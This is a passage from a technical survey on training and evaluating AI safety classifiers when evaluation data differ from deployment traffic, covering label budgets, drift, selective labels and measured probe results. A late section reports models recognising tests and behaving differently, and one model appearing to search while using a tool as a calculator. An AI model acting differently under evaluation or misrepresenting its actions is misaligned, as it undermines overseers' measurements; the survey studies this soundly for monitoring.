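| a = 2/3 (κ = 2 or γ = 2) | 37,000 | 1,111 | 741 | 1.5 |
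| a = 1/2 (κ = 4 or γ = 3) | 625 | 25 | 12.5 | 0.25 |
| Tilt τ = 0.1, s = 1 | 607 | 86 | 12 | 0.005 |

The developer should buy proxy labels up to a number that does not depend on the total budget, then spend the rest on deployment labels. If the budget is too small to reach that number, it should all go on proxy labels. When a is 1 or more, as with full coverage and equally strong labels, the developer should spend the whole budget on proxy labels, however large it is.

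In the last two rows, a developer with 10,000 proxy labels has bought far too many. With the tilt, the last 9,393 proxy labels cost as much as 188 deployment labels but are only as useful as 13.

These figures are illustrative because they ignore constants and assume that the developer knows the exponents, and the best purchase is very sensitive to both. If proxy labels were worth twice as much as the formula implies, the best purchase at a = 2/3 would be eight times as large.

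Fortunately, misjudging a affects the choice of which labels to buy much more than it affects the resulting effective sample size. At a = 2/3, the developer with 10,000 proxy labels and 500 deployment labels should buy another 27,000 proxy labels, which would raise the effective sample size from 964 to 1,611. Spending the same money on deployment labels would raise it to 1,505.

Buying from only one source can also be reasonable, provided it is the source that reaches the target at lower cost. To reach an effective sample of 2,500 at a = 2/3, proxy labels alone and deployment labels alone would each cost as much as 2,500 deployment labels, while the best mixture would cost as much as 2,130. At any other target, the percentage gap in cost between the cheaper single source and the best mixture is smaller.

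### Requesting labels where the evaluations are thin

Kpotufe and Martinet's rule for requesting labels, which extends an earlier procedure by Berlind and Urner, can be used without knowing any of the exponents. The developer starts with the labelled evaluations and a pool of unlabelled traffic, chooses k, and finds the 2k nearest neighbours of each unlabelled conversation in the combined data, counting the conversation itself. If fewer than k of them are labelled or already on the request list, the developer adds the conversation to the list. With k = 5, for example, the developer requests a label for a deployment conversation when fewer than five of its ten nearest neighbours have one or are due to get one.

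The rule repeats this check, doubling k each time, so the labelled set covers the traffic at every scale the classifier might use. The adaptive nearest-neighbour vote described earlier then classifies new conversations. Up to logarithmic factors, its excess risk shrinks at the same rate as it would if reviewers had labelled the whole pool.

The rule is also unlikely to request any labels when

n_P^(d/(d+κ)) ≥ C · n_Q

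where n_Q is now the size of the unlabelled pool and C depends on d and κ. The power comes from the smallest neighbourhoods that the rule checks, which hold only a few deployment conversations. Even in the worst-covered part of the traffic, proxy conversations are at least as numerous in them if n_P^(d/(d+κ)) is at least n_Q.

With d = 2, κ = 2 and 10,000 proxy labels, this threshold is a pool of 100 conversations, ignoring constants. The minimax rate implies that deployment labels start to matter only at about 464. The rule therefore collects some unnecessary labels, because the final vote uses larger neighbourhoods than the smallest ones checked. Kpotufe and Martinet leave open whether a method that doesn't know the smoothness and margin exponents can have a tighter threshold.

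The guarantee on the error also requires a very large sample. Even if its unspecified constants are 1, the sample must contain about 24 million conversations, labelled or not. The rule itself is easy to run on far fewer conversations.

A more serious limitation is that the rule assumes covariate shift, η_P = η_Q. It never requests a label where evaluations are plentiful, so it would not reveal that evaluators had labelled those conversations under a stricter policy. A developer who isn't sure the assumption holds should spend part of the budget labelling randomly chosen traffic.

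### Buying until the error is low enough

Hanneke and Kpotufe start from a target instead of a budget. The developer wants a classifier from a fixed family with a deployment excess risk of at most ε, as cheaply as possible, and has plenty of unlabelled traffic. Their procedure works in rounds:

1. Spend an equal amount on proxy labels and on deployment labels, doubling the amount each round.
2. If the deployment labels alone now guarantee an excess risk of at most ε, stop and return the deployment fit.
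3. Otherwise, find every classifier that the proxy labels cannot distinguish from the best proxy fit. If none of them disagrees with that fit on more than ε/4 of the unlabelled traffic, stop and return the proxy fit.

Step 3 works because a classifier's error rate can't exceed another's by more than the share of traffic on which they disagree. If P and Q have the same best classifier, it is almost certainly among those found in step 3, so the proxy fit can be only slightly worse. The developer doesn't have to estimate how well the proxy transfers.

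The total cost is within constant and logarithmic factors of the cost of using only the cheaper source. If prices are proportional to the number of labels, the doubling accounts for a factor of at most about four.

For the nine-number probe with noise-free labels and ε = 0.05, we would need about 200 deployment labels if we used no proxy labels. Using only proxy labels, we would need 200 at ρ = 1, 4,000 at ρ = 2 and 80,000 at ρ = 3. If a proxy label costs a fiftieth as much as a deployment label, these cost the same as 4, 80 and 1,600 deployment labels, so the proxy is cheaper at ρ = 1 and ρ = 2. Label noise favours deployment labels, because we can use unlabelled traffic to estimate how often classifiers disagree but not to tell which of them is right. With both noise exponents at 1/2, the number of deployment labels needed rises to about 890, but the number of proxy labels needed rises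 to 80,000 even if classifiers disagree equally often on evaluations and traffic.

The stopping rule is conservative. With 10,000 noise-free proxy labels, ρ = 1 and constants of 1, step 3 can certify only that the excess risk is below about 0.1 at 95% confidence, although the actual excess risk should be on the order of 0.001.

The procedure can also stop at the wrong classifier if the best classifier for the proxy data differs from the best one for deployment. In the earlier example with boundaries at 0.3 and 0.5, enough proxy labels would make it return a threshold near 0.3, the evaluators' boundary. This is more likely because one deployment label costs as much as 50 proxy labels. Comparing the two fits on the deployment labels before accepting the proxy fit would usually catch an error this large.

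### How many recent labels to keep

After launch, topics and slang change, and reviewers' policies may change too, so old deployment labels become a kind of proxy data. The usual remedy is to train on a window of the r most recent labels.

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, divide the error into two parts. The statistical error is of order √(d_H/r), as for any sample of size r. The drift error comes from using labels that describe past traffic. If no classifier's error rate changes by more than Δ from one label to the next, the drift error is at most about Δr. With d_H = 1 and constants ignored, the total is

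r^(−1/2) + Δr

Setting the derivative to zero gives r = (1/(2Δ))^(2/3). At Δ = 0.0001, where error rates can change by one percentage point over 100 labels, the best window is about 290 labels and the total is 0.088. The total changes little near the minimum. It is 0.095 with all 500 deployment labels, 0.110 with only the latest 100 and 0.132 with 1,000. For the nine-number probe, the best window is about 630 labels and the total rises to 0.19.

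Δ depends on how fast the developer buys labels, because it measures drift per label. Suppose the traffic changes by up to one percentage point a week. At 100 labels a week, Δ is 0.0001 and the best window covers about three weeks. At 800 labels a week, Δ is an eighth as large, the best window is about 1,170 labels, or a week and a half, and the total error halves to 0.044. Without drift, halving the error takes only four times as many labels, and the developer buys them once instead of every week.

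In general, the best window gives an error of order (d_H Δ)^(1/3). Long proved this bound in 1998, building on work that began with Helmbold and Long in 1991, and no method can improve on it when label noise can take any form. If the labels are noise-free, the statistical error falls to d_H/r, so the best window is √(d_H/Δ) and the error is of order (d_H Δ)^(1/2). At d_H = 1 and Δ = 0.0001, the window is 100 labels and the total error is 0.02.

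*Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the better rate still holds, up to logarithmic factors, with some label noise. The result assumes that the best classifier belongs to the family and that each label's probability of contradicting it is at most some fixed number below 1/2. For a safety classifier, the second assumption would mean that no conversation's labels are close to evenly split.

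The method behind this result searches the whole family, which would take far too long for linear classifiers with many inputs. Ma and colleagues also give a fast algorithm for linear classifiers when no conversations lie close to the boundary, but its error scales with Δ^(1/3). They prove that a broad class of efficient methods can't do better, even if every label has the same chance of being wrong. At Δ = 0.0001, the fast algorithm retrains only about once every 8,550 labels.

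### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

Developers don't know Δ, and earlier methods needed an upper bound on it in advance, but Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm does not. It starts with a window containing only the latest label. At each window size r, it finds the classifier whose error rate differs most between the latest r labels and the latest 2r. If sampling noise could explain the difference, it doubles the window, and otherwise it stops at r. For many families, including linear classifiers, finding this difference amounts to training one classifier on the latest 2r labels after flipping the more recent r labels.

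The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best trade-off over all windows, apart from a very small logarithmic term. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a better order of error, for any schedule of how far the distribution may have moved over the last r labels.

The guarantee depends on how far past traffic is from current traffic, not on the sum of all the changes in between. If traffic keeps alternating between two similar patterns, the sum grows without limit while the distance stays small. The algorithm can then use a long history, whereas a developer who relied on Δ alone would discard most of it.

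With few labels, though, the algorithm can't detect drift. At 95% confidence and with constants of 1, its test allows for so much noise that it could not stop before r = 4,096, even if every correct label had just reversed. A developer with 500 labels would always get a window of 256, the largest power of two that fits. At this scale, the developer might do better to compare a few windows on the newest labels, which uses some labels but not thousands. The theory also assumes that labels are independent, which may not hold when one user sends many similar conversations.

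Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, get a similar guarantee without choosing a window. They use wavelets, which represent a history by the differences between averages over blocks of various lengths. Their method sets the small differences to zero, since these are probably noise, and reconstructs the current value from the rest. It trains a classifier once, whereas Mazzetto and Upfal's method trains about log n times. More elaborate wavelets can also follow a steady trend, which a window average lags behind. These did better in the paper's simulations, though they don't always have as good a guarantee.

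### Drift that doesn't move the best classifier

A change in error rates doesn't always make old labels misleading. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, study regression with squared loss and measure how far the best predictor moves, instead of how much any predictor's loss changes. If only the noise in the outcomes changes, every predictor's loss rises or falls by the same amount and the best one stays the same. A developer following the usual drift bound would discard old data, but keeping all of it is better. The same is true when the inputs change and the model is correct, provided the old data still vary in every direction that the model uses.

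Even when the best predictor moves, a small movement adds less excess loss than the usual bound implies, because the excess loss is proportional to the square of the movement. Suppose the predictor has one coefficient, which moves by at most 0.0001 per observation. Ignoring constants, the usual bound gives a window of about 100 observations and guarantees an excess loss of 0.01. Brock and Nagler's analysis gives a window of about 460 observations and an excess loss of 0.002. A similar squaring occurs with Chen and Feng's tilted boundaries, so the window of 290 labels may be too short for classifiers like those.

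Brock and Nagler's earlier paper, *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026), covers sudden breaks, such as a new review policy. A longer window again reduces the estimation error but brings in labels from before the break. De Silva and colleagues' threshold example shows when those labels help. Suppose the policy changed 200 labels ago and the developer has 300 older ones. Training on only the 200 new labels gives a squared error of 1/200, or 0.005. Using all 500 gives 1/500 + (0.6 · gap)², where the gap is the distance between the old and new thresholds in standard deviations. The older labels help if the gap is below about 0.09.

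### When users react to the classifier

The drift bounds assume that traffic changes in the same way whichever classifier the developer deploys. If users learn what the classifier flags and reword their requests, each release changes the traffic that the new classifier was trained to handle. The change can also be abrupt, so a limit on drift per label may not hold just after a release, when all the available labels describe users' behaviour under the previous classifier.

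The standard remedy is to retrain on the new traffic and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues showed in 2020 that this process converges if users' reaction is weak relative to the curvature of the training loss, a result recalled in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026). For example, suppose that raising a threshold by 0.1 changes the traffic so that the best threshold rises by 0.05. Each round of retraining then halves the distance to a stable threshold, which is the best one for the traffic it produces. If the best threshold rises by 0.12 instead, each round increases the distance.

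Anagnostides and colleagues show that once the reaction is slightly above the limit, finding a stable classifier is, in the worst case, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Stronger regularisation (a larger penalty on the classifier's weights) can restore convergence, but it may also remove the useful solutions. A stable classifier isn't necessarily a good one, since another might make fewer errors on the traffic it produces.

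When reviewers read only the conversations that the classifier flags, retraining can fail even if users don't react. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this for decisions such as loans, where the lender sees repayment only from accepted applicants. In safety terms, their example has two kinds of conversation, both always harmful. The classifier flags the first kind, which is 10% of the total, and passes the second. The classifier has one adjustable number, which raises the score of the first kind and lowers the score of the second by the same amount. With labels for all conversations, training would set this number to zero. With labels for only the flagged ones, training sets it as high as allowed, and the classifier becomes as confident as it can be that 90% of the harmful conversations are harmless.

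Valdrighi and colleagues propose training with a pessimistic loss for unreviewed cases, based on a known range for each case's label probability. In a lending simulation, this did almost as well as retraining with every label. Their bound on the distance from the fully labelled solution is proportional to the average width of that range across all traffic, counting reviewed cases as zero. If a developer reviews only the 1% of traffic that a classifier flags and knows nothing about the rest, the average is 0.99 and the bound is of little use. If the developer knows that every unflagged conversation has at most a 1% chance of being harmful, the average drops to about 0.01.

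The most direct way to learn about unflagged traffic is to review a random sample of it, but missed harms are rare. If 0.1% of conversations are harmful, and the classifier flags 90% of those and 1% of harmless ones, about one unflagged conversation in 10,000 is harmful. A random sample of 500 would have only a 5% chance of containing one.

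## What has been measured on safety classifiers

AI companies and research groups have measured how well safety classifiers trained on synthetic or evaluation data work on more realistic conversations. None estimated κ, γ, ρ or any other exponent, or compared a classifier's errors with a minimax rate, so their results test the theory's assumptions more than its formulas. Most used public datasets in place of real traffic, since few companies publish results on real conversations.

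### Adding a few deployment labels to a large proxy set

The most direct test of pooling is still the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, who had about 8,000 synthetic conversations and at most 256 deployment examples. In the main comparison, they trained a probe on the synthetic data and then continued training it for 20 passes over the deployment examples alone, so the proxy labels affected the result only through the starting point. They also tried merging the two samples, with each deployment example repeated five times. This gives a proxy weight u of 0.98 with 32 deployment examples and 0.86 with 256. Merging did slightly worse than continued training, but they tried only this one weighting.

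The benefit of proxy data shrank here as the deployment sample grew. Every model in the theory predicts this, so telling the models apart would require varying the number of proxy labels too. For each proxy sample size, a developer would find how many deployment labels alone give the same error. If 1,000 proxy labels matched 100 deployment labels and 10,000 matched 464, the proxy sample's value in deployment labels would be growing as n_P^(2/3), as it does for κ = 2 or γ = 2 in the running example. If they instead matched 91 and 99, that value would be close to a ceiling, as with a tilt of 0.1.

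The experimental setup also favoured pooling. GPT-4o labelled both the synthetic and the deployment data, so the two samples shared a labelling rule. McKenzie and colleagues removed conversations that GPT-4o rated between 4 and 7 out of 10 for stakes, which left few deployment inputs with η_Q near 1/2. They then balanced the datasets so that half of each was high-stakes. The remaining difference was mostly in the inputs, and it was large. Average length ranged from 23 to 804 tokens across the deployment datasets, compared with 99 in the synthetic data.

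*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) argues that the amount of synthetic data a probe needs depends on how well the data cover the deployment domain. It compares synthetic data written from the concept alone with data written from a description of the traffic. Kpotufe and Martinet's lower bound doesn't rule out using unlabelled traffic this way, because it takes the proxy distribution as given, and a developer who generates synthetic data can change that distribution.

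### Different inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 3,175 prompts, of which 1,928 were short cyberattack requests, 1,206 were short harmless prompts and 41 were multi-turn attacks. They set the probes' thresholds using other short prompts. The table shows how five probes did on short and long test prompts.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
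|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (a weighted average over tokens) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within short windows, highest window counts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of 20 scores, each from its highest-scoring token | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The miss rates for long attacks in the first four rows are all multiples of 1/231, which suggests a test set of 231 such prompts. That is enough to distinguish a 3% miss rate from 88%, but not from 1%.

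The first two probes average over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage in a very long prompt has little effect on the score. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) gives the same explanation for why averaging probes are weak on long inputs.

The first four probes were trained without long prompts, so κ may be infinite for all four, yet one missed almost every long attack and another missed none. This supports Hanneke and Kpotufe's point that transfer depends on the family of classifiers as well as on P and Q. All four probes missed between 9% and 14% of short attacks, so those results were of little use for predicting how each would do on long ones. Training on long prompts also worked, at 22 times the training cost.

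Cunningham and colleagues found a similar problem with choosing a classifier on proxy data. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons, and tested on harmless prompts and about 6,500 harmful ones, some of them collected from human testers. Classifiers made by retraining only the last layers of a large model had clearly higher loss on the synthetic validation data than fully trained models with the same test performance. A developer choosing by validation loss would have rejected them for models that needed more compute and performed no better on the test. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* proves that this difficulty is general.

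Kramár and colleagues' attention probe also missed more attacks in multi-turn conversations (36%) than in short ones (10%). Some of that gap probably arises because multi-turn attacks are harder to detect, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier with no probe training, also missed more of them (14%, compared with 9% of short ones).

A developer can see from unlabelled traffic that production prompts are longer than the training prompts. Measuring how much the extra length hurts the classifier requires labelled examples, but these don't have to come from traffic. Kramár and colleagues built their long attacks from short ones, so they could reuse the short attacks' labels.

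The same idea can give a rough error estimate without any labels. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tests the effect of adding retrieved documents to a user's query, as many chatbots do. The added documents changed input classifiers' verdicts in 3–24% of cases, depending on the classifier, averaging 10.9%. If the documents don't affect whether the query is harmful, then whenever the two verdicts differ, one must be wrong. The error rate, averaged over queries with and without the documents, is therefore at least half the share of changed verdicts, or about 5% on average and 12% for the classifier whose verdicts changed most often. Most of the changes were from right to wrong.

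False-alarm rates also vary with the subject of a conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on Anthropic's input and output classifiers, reports false alarms on 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but on 26% of those from GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Anthropic puts the overall increase in refusals of harmless queries at 0.38%, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic for the next version. A small group of users can have a much higher rate with little effect on such averages. If questions like those in GPQA made up 0.1% of traffic, a 26% false-alarm rate on them would add only 0.03 percentage points to the average. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on both question sets, so more capacity may help even without more representative data.

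*Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose developers wrote synthetic prompts in the style of their main test set. These prompts, along with changes to training and calibration, gave it a narrow lead over an existing Polish classifier, though knowing the test's style in advance makes the test easier. The developers also found 899 of the 900 prompts from another benchmark in their training data. Without this check, they would have reported an almost perfect F1 score of 0.997 on that benchmark. (F1 combines the share of harmful cases that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct.) Nearly all the theorems assume independent samples, and copied prompts violate that assumption. A text search can find exact copies without any labels.

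### A good ranking with a poor threshold

Many studies report how well a classifier ranks cases, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Probes that McKenzie and colleagues trained on synthetic data averaged an AUROC above 0.91 across six datasets with 6,461 test conversations. But when false alarms were limited to 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%.

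*AgentDecept* (2026) tests a probe that detects falsification by AI agents and has an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 57% of cases when false alarms were limited to 2% of neutral turns, but 19% when the limit was 1%. These limits apply to single turns, not whole tasks. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about a third of 20-turn tasks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) includes the unit an alarm refers to among the things to audit before trusting a probe in use.

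A shift may make the threshold wrong even when it preserves the ranking. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes that stay fixed while the language model they read is updated. The updates changed the false-alarm rate at the old threshold but hardly changed AUROC, so a rule based on AUROC missed most of the failures. This resembles Reeve and colleagues' model with one cell and no misfit, where only the threshold is wrong.

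Resetting the threshold on stored or fresh harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target without any harmful examples. Repairs estimated from live traffic were biased or vulnerable to changes in how common harm was. Even when almost all traffic is harmless, whether the share flagged is a good estimate of the false-alarm rate depends on the target. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, the estimate is good at a target of 1%. But a threshold that flags 0.1% of traffic could be flagging only harmful conversations, in which case its false-alarm rate is zero and the developer has set it too high.

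Some technical differences between training and deployment seem harmless. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) covers 768 probes and finds that probes on prompts still work when the model runs with a different batch size or numerical precision. By contrast, *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* reports that shifting a safety classifier's inputs by about one degree reduced AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, while average confidence fell by only 14%. A developer who watched only the confidence scores could miss the drop in AUROC. However, these shifts were artificial, and the real model updates in the previous study harmed the ranking far less.

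### Different labelling rules

Classifiers often do much worse under a different policy. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a classifier, Roblox Guard 1.0, and a benchmark with finer categories of harm than usual. Most existing classifiers did poorly on this benchmark, including some that did well on standard tests, and a few had F1 scores below 30%.

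It's hard to tell how much of that drop comes from the labelling rule, because the conversations also differ and F1 depends on how common harm is. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful conversations and flags 1% of harmless ones has an F1 of 94% when half the conversations are harmful, but only 15% when 0.1% are. The twelve-point gap in detection rates that Sandoval and Topcu found is more informative because they compared violations inside and outside the training policy on the same dataset.

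*Poly-Guard* (2025) tests 19 classifiers in eight domains, such as social media, each with its own safety policies. Different classifiers did well in different domains, but their relative performance was similar across subdomains of the same domain. This suggests that domains could serve as the cells in Reeve and colleagues' model. But eight cells are too many for the 500 deployment labels in the running example, because learning their cuts would add an error of about 0.064, more than the 0.045 from deployment labels alone.

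The concept may also be too broad for one classifier. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, looked for a single probe that would detect every kind of deception. The best one improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing a separate probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 is inflated because they chose the probes after seeing the test results, but experiments on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knows the kind of deception in advance could reach it.

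Unlabelled traffic cannot show whether the labelling rules differ, so the easiest check may be to have the deployment reviewers relabel a random sample of the evaluations. If they disagree with the original label on 10% of 200 examples, the standard error of that rate is about two percentage points, and the disagreements show the topics on which the policies differ. The check doesn't cover kinds of conversation that appear only in the traffic.

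### Models that recognise a test

Some classifiers judge the AI model's behaviour, such as whether a reply is deceptive, instead of the user's request. Evaluations of these classifiers can be misleading if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI notes that this recognition has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 98.9–100% of the conversations from each group of traditional evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.4% of those from ChatGPT traffic. The distance D defined by Ben-David and colleagues is therefore at least 0.93 for any family of classifiers whose disagreement regions include this detector's decisions, so their bound guarantees almost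 nothing. However, these evaluations included mathematics and coding tests with obvious exam formats, so evaluations written to resemble user chats might be harder to detect.

A model that recognises a test may or may not behave differently. If it does, the same user request can lead to deception more often in deployment than in the evaluation. For a classifier that reads only the request and predicts deception, this is posterior drift, with η_P below η_Q. For a probe that reads the model's activations, the inputs may change too, because the activations may reflect whether the model has recognised a test. A probe trained on evaluations could then rely on signs of a test that are absent from real traffic.

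The difference can also grow between versions of a model. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that the measured rate of test awareness rose from 2% early in one training run to 20.6% late in the same run. A correction a developer estimated on one version may therefore be wrong for the next.

One remedy is to build evaluations from real traffic. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the resulting conversations as evaluations, almost the same share as for real traffic.

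They used this method to forecast how often new models would misbehave, drawing on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts were right about the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for forecasts from prompts chosen to be difficult. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card that error rates on these difficult prompts don't represent average traffic. But for GPT-5.4, assuming unchanged rates worked about as well overall as the new method.

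The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts was for using the browser tool as a calculator while appearing to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the live system. Williams and colleagues estimate that, with those removed, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in users' conversations between releases therefore contributed less to the largest errors than these technical differences did.

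Older public conversations are a weaker substitute. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023–2024. Across five models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds most closely tied to tool use and multi-step tasks, which are rare in WildChat. This fits the theory's account of poor coverage, in which errors are largest on the traffic that the proxy data lack.

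Both studies estimated overall rates, which is easier than classifying each conversation correctly. They also used the same automated graders on the simulated and real conversations, so agreement between the two doesn't show that the graders were right.

### Which assumptions a developer can check

The table sets out what a developer can learn about each assumption from unlabelled traffic and what else is needed.

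| Assumption | What unlabelled traffic can show | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations cover the traffic (small κ) | Which conversations have few evaluations nearby | Labels to learn the right decision there |
| Evaluators and reviewers apply the same rule | Nothing | Evaluations relabelled by deployment reviewers |
| η_P and η_Q are on the same side of 1/2 | Nothing | Deployment labels on every topic that matters |
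| The old threshold still gives the intended false-alarm rate | A rough answer, if harm is much rarer than the permitted false alarms | Known harmless examples |
| The classifier still catches harmful conversations | Verdicts that change when they shouldn't | Labelled harmful examples |
| The model behaves the same in tests | Whether it recognises tests more often than traffic | Graded replies from real traffic |

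*CorrectGuard* (2026) tries to fill some of these gaps by predicting a classifier's mistakes on a new dataset from its known mistakes on others. The most consistent methods gave a language model labelled examples in its prompt. They improved the accuracy of these predictions by 10 to 26 percentage points over assuming that the classifier is always right. Two of the three methods helped on 11 of the 13 datasets. But the predictions were generally less useful for more accurate classifiers, and they rely on mistakes following similar patterns in the old and new data. Han and colleagues' result implies that such predictions can't replace labels when users start writing in a way that none of the labelled data covers.

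The condition that η_P and η_Q stay on the same side of 1/2 is especially hard to check, because it has to hold for each kind of conversation. Suppose the developer divides the 500 deployment labels equally among ten topics. If a topic's labels are split nearly evenly between harmful and harmless, 50 labels estimate the harmful share with a standard error of about seven percentage points. If 60% of the evaluations on that topic are harmful but only 40% of the traffic is, the developer will probably notice. If the shares are 55% and 45%, the correct decision is still reversed, but the developer will usually miss it.
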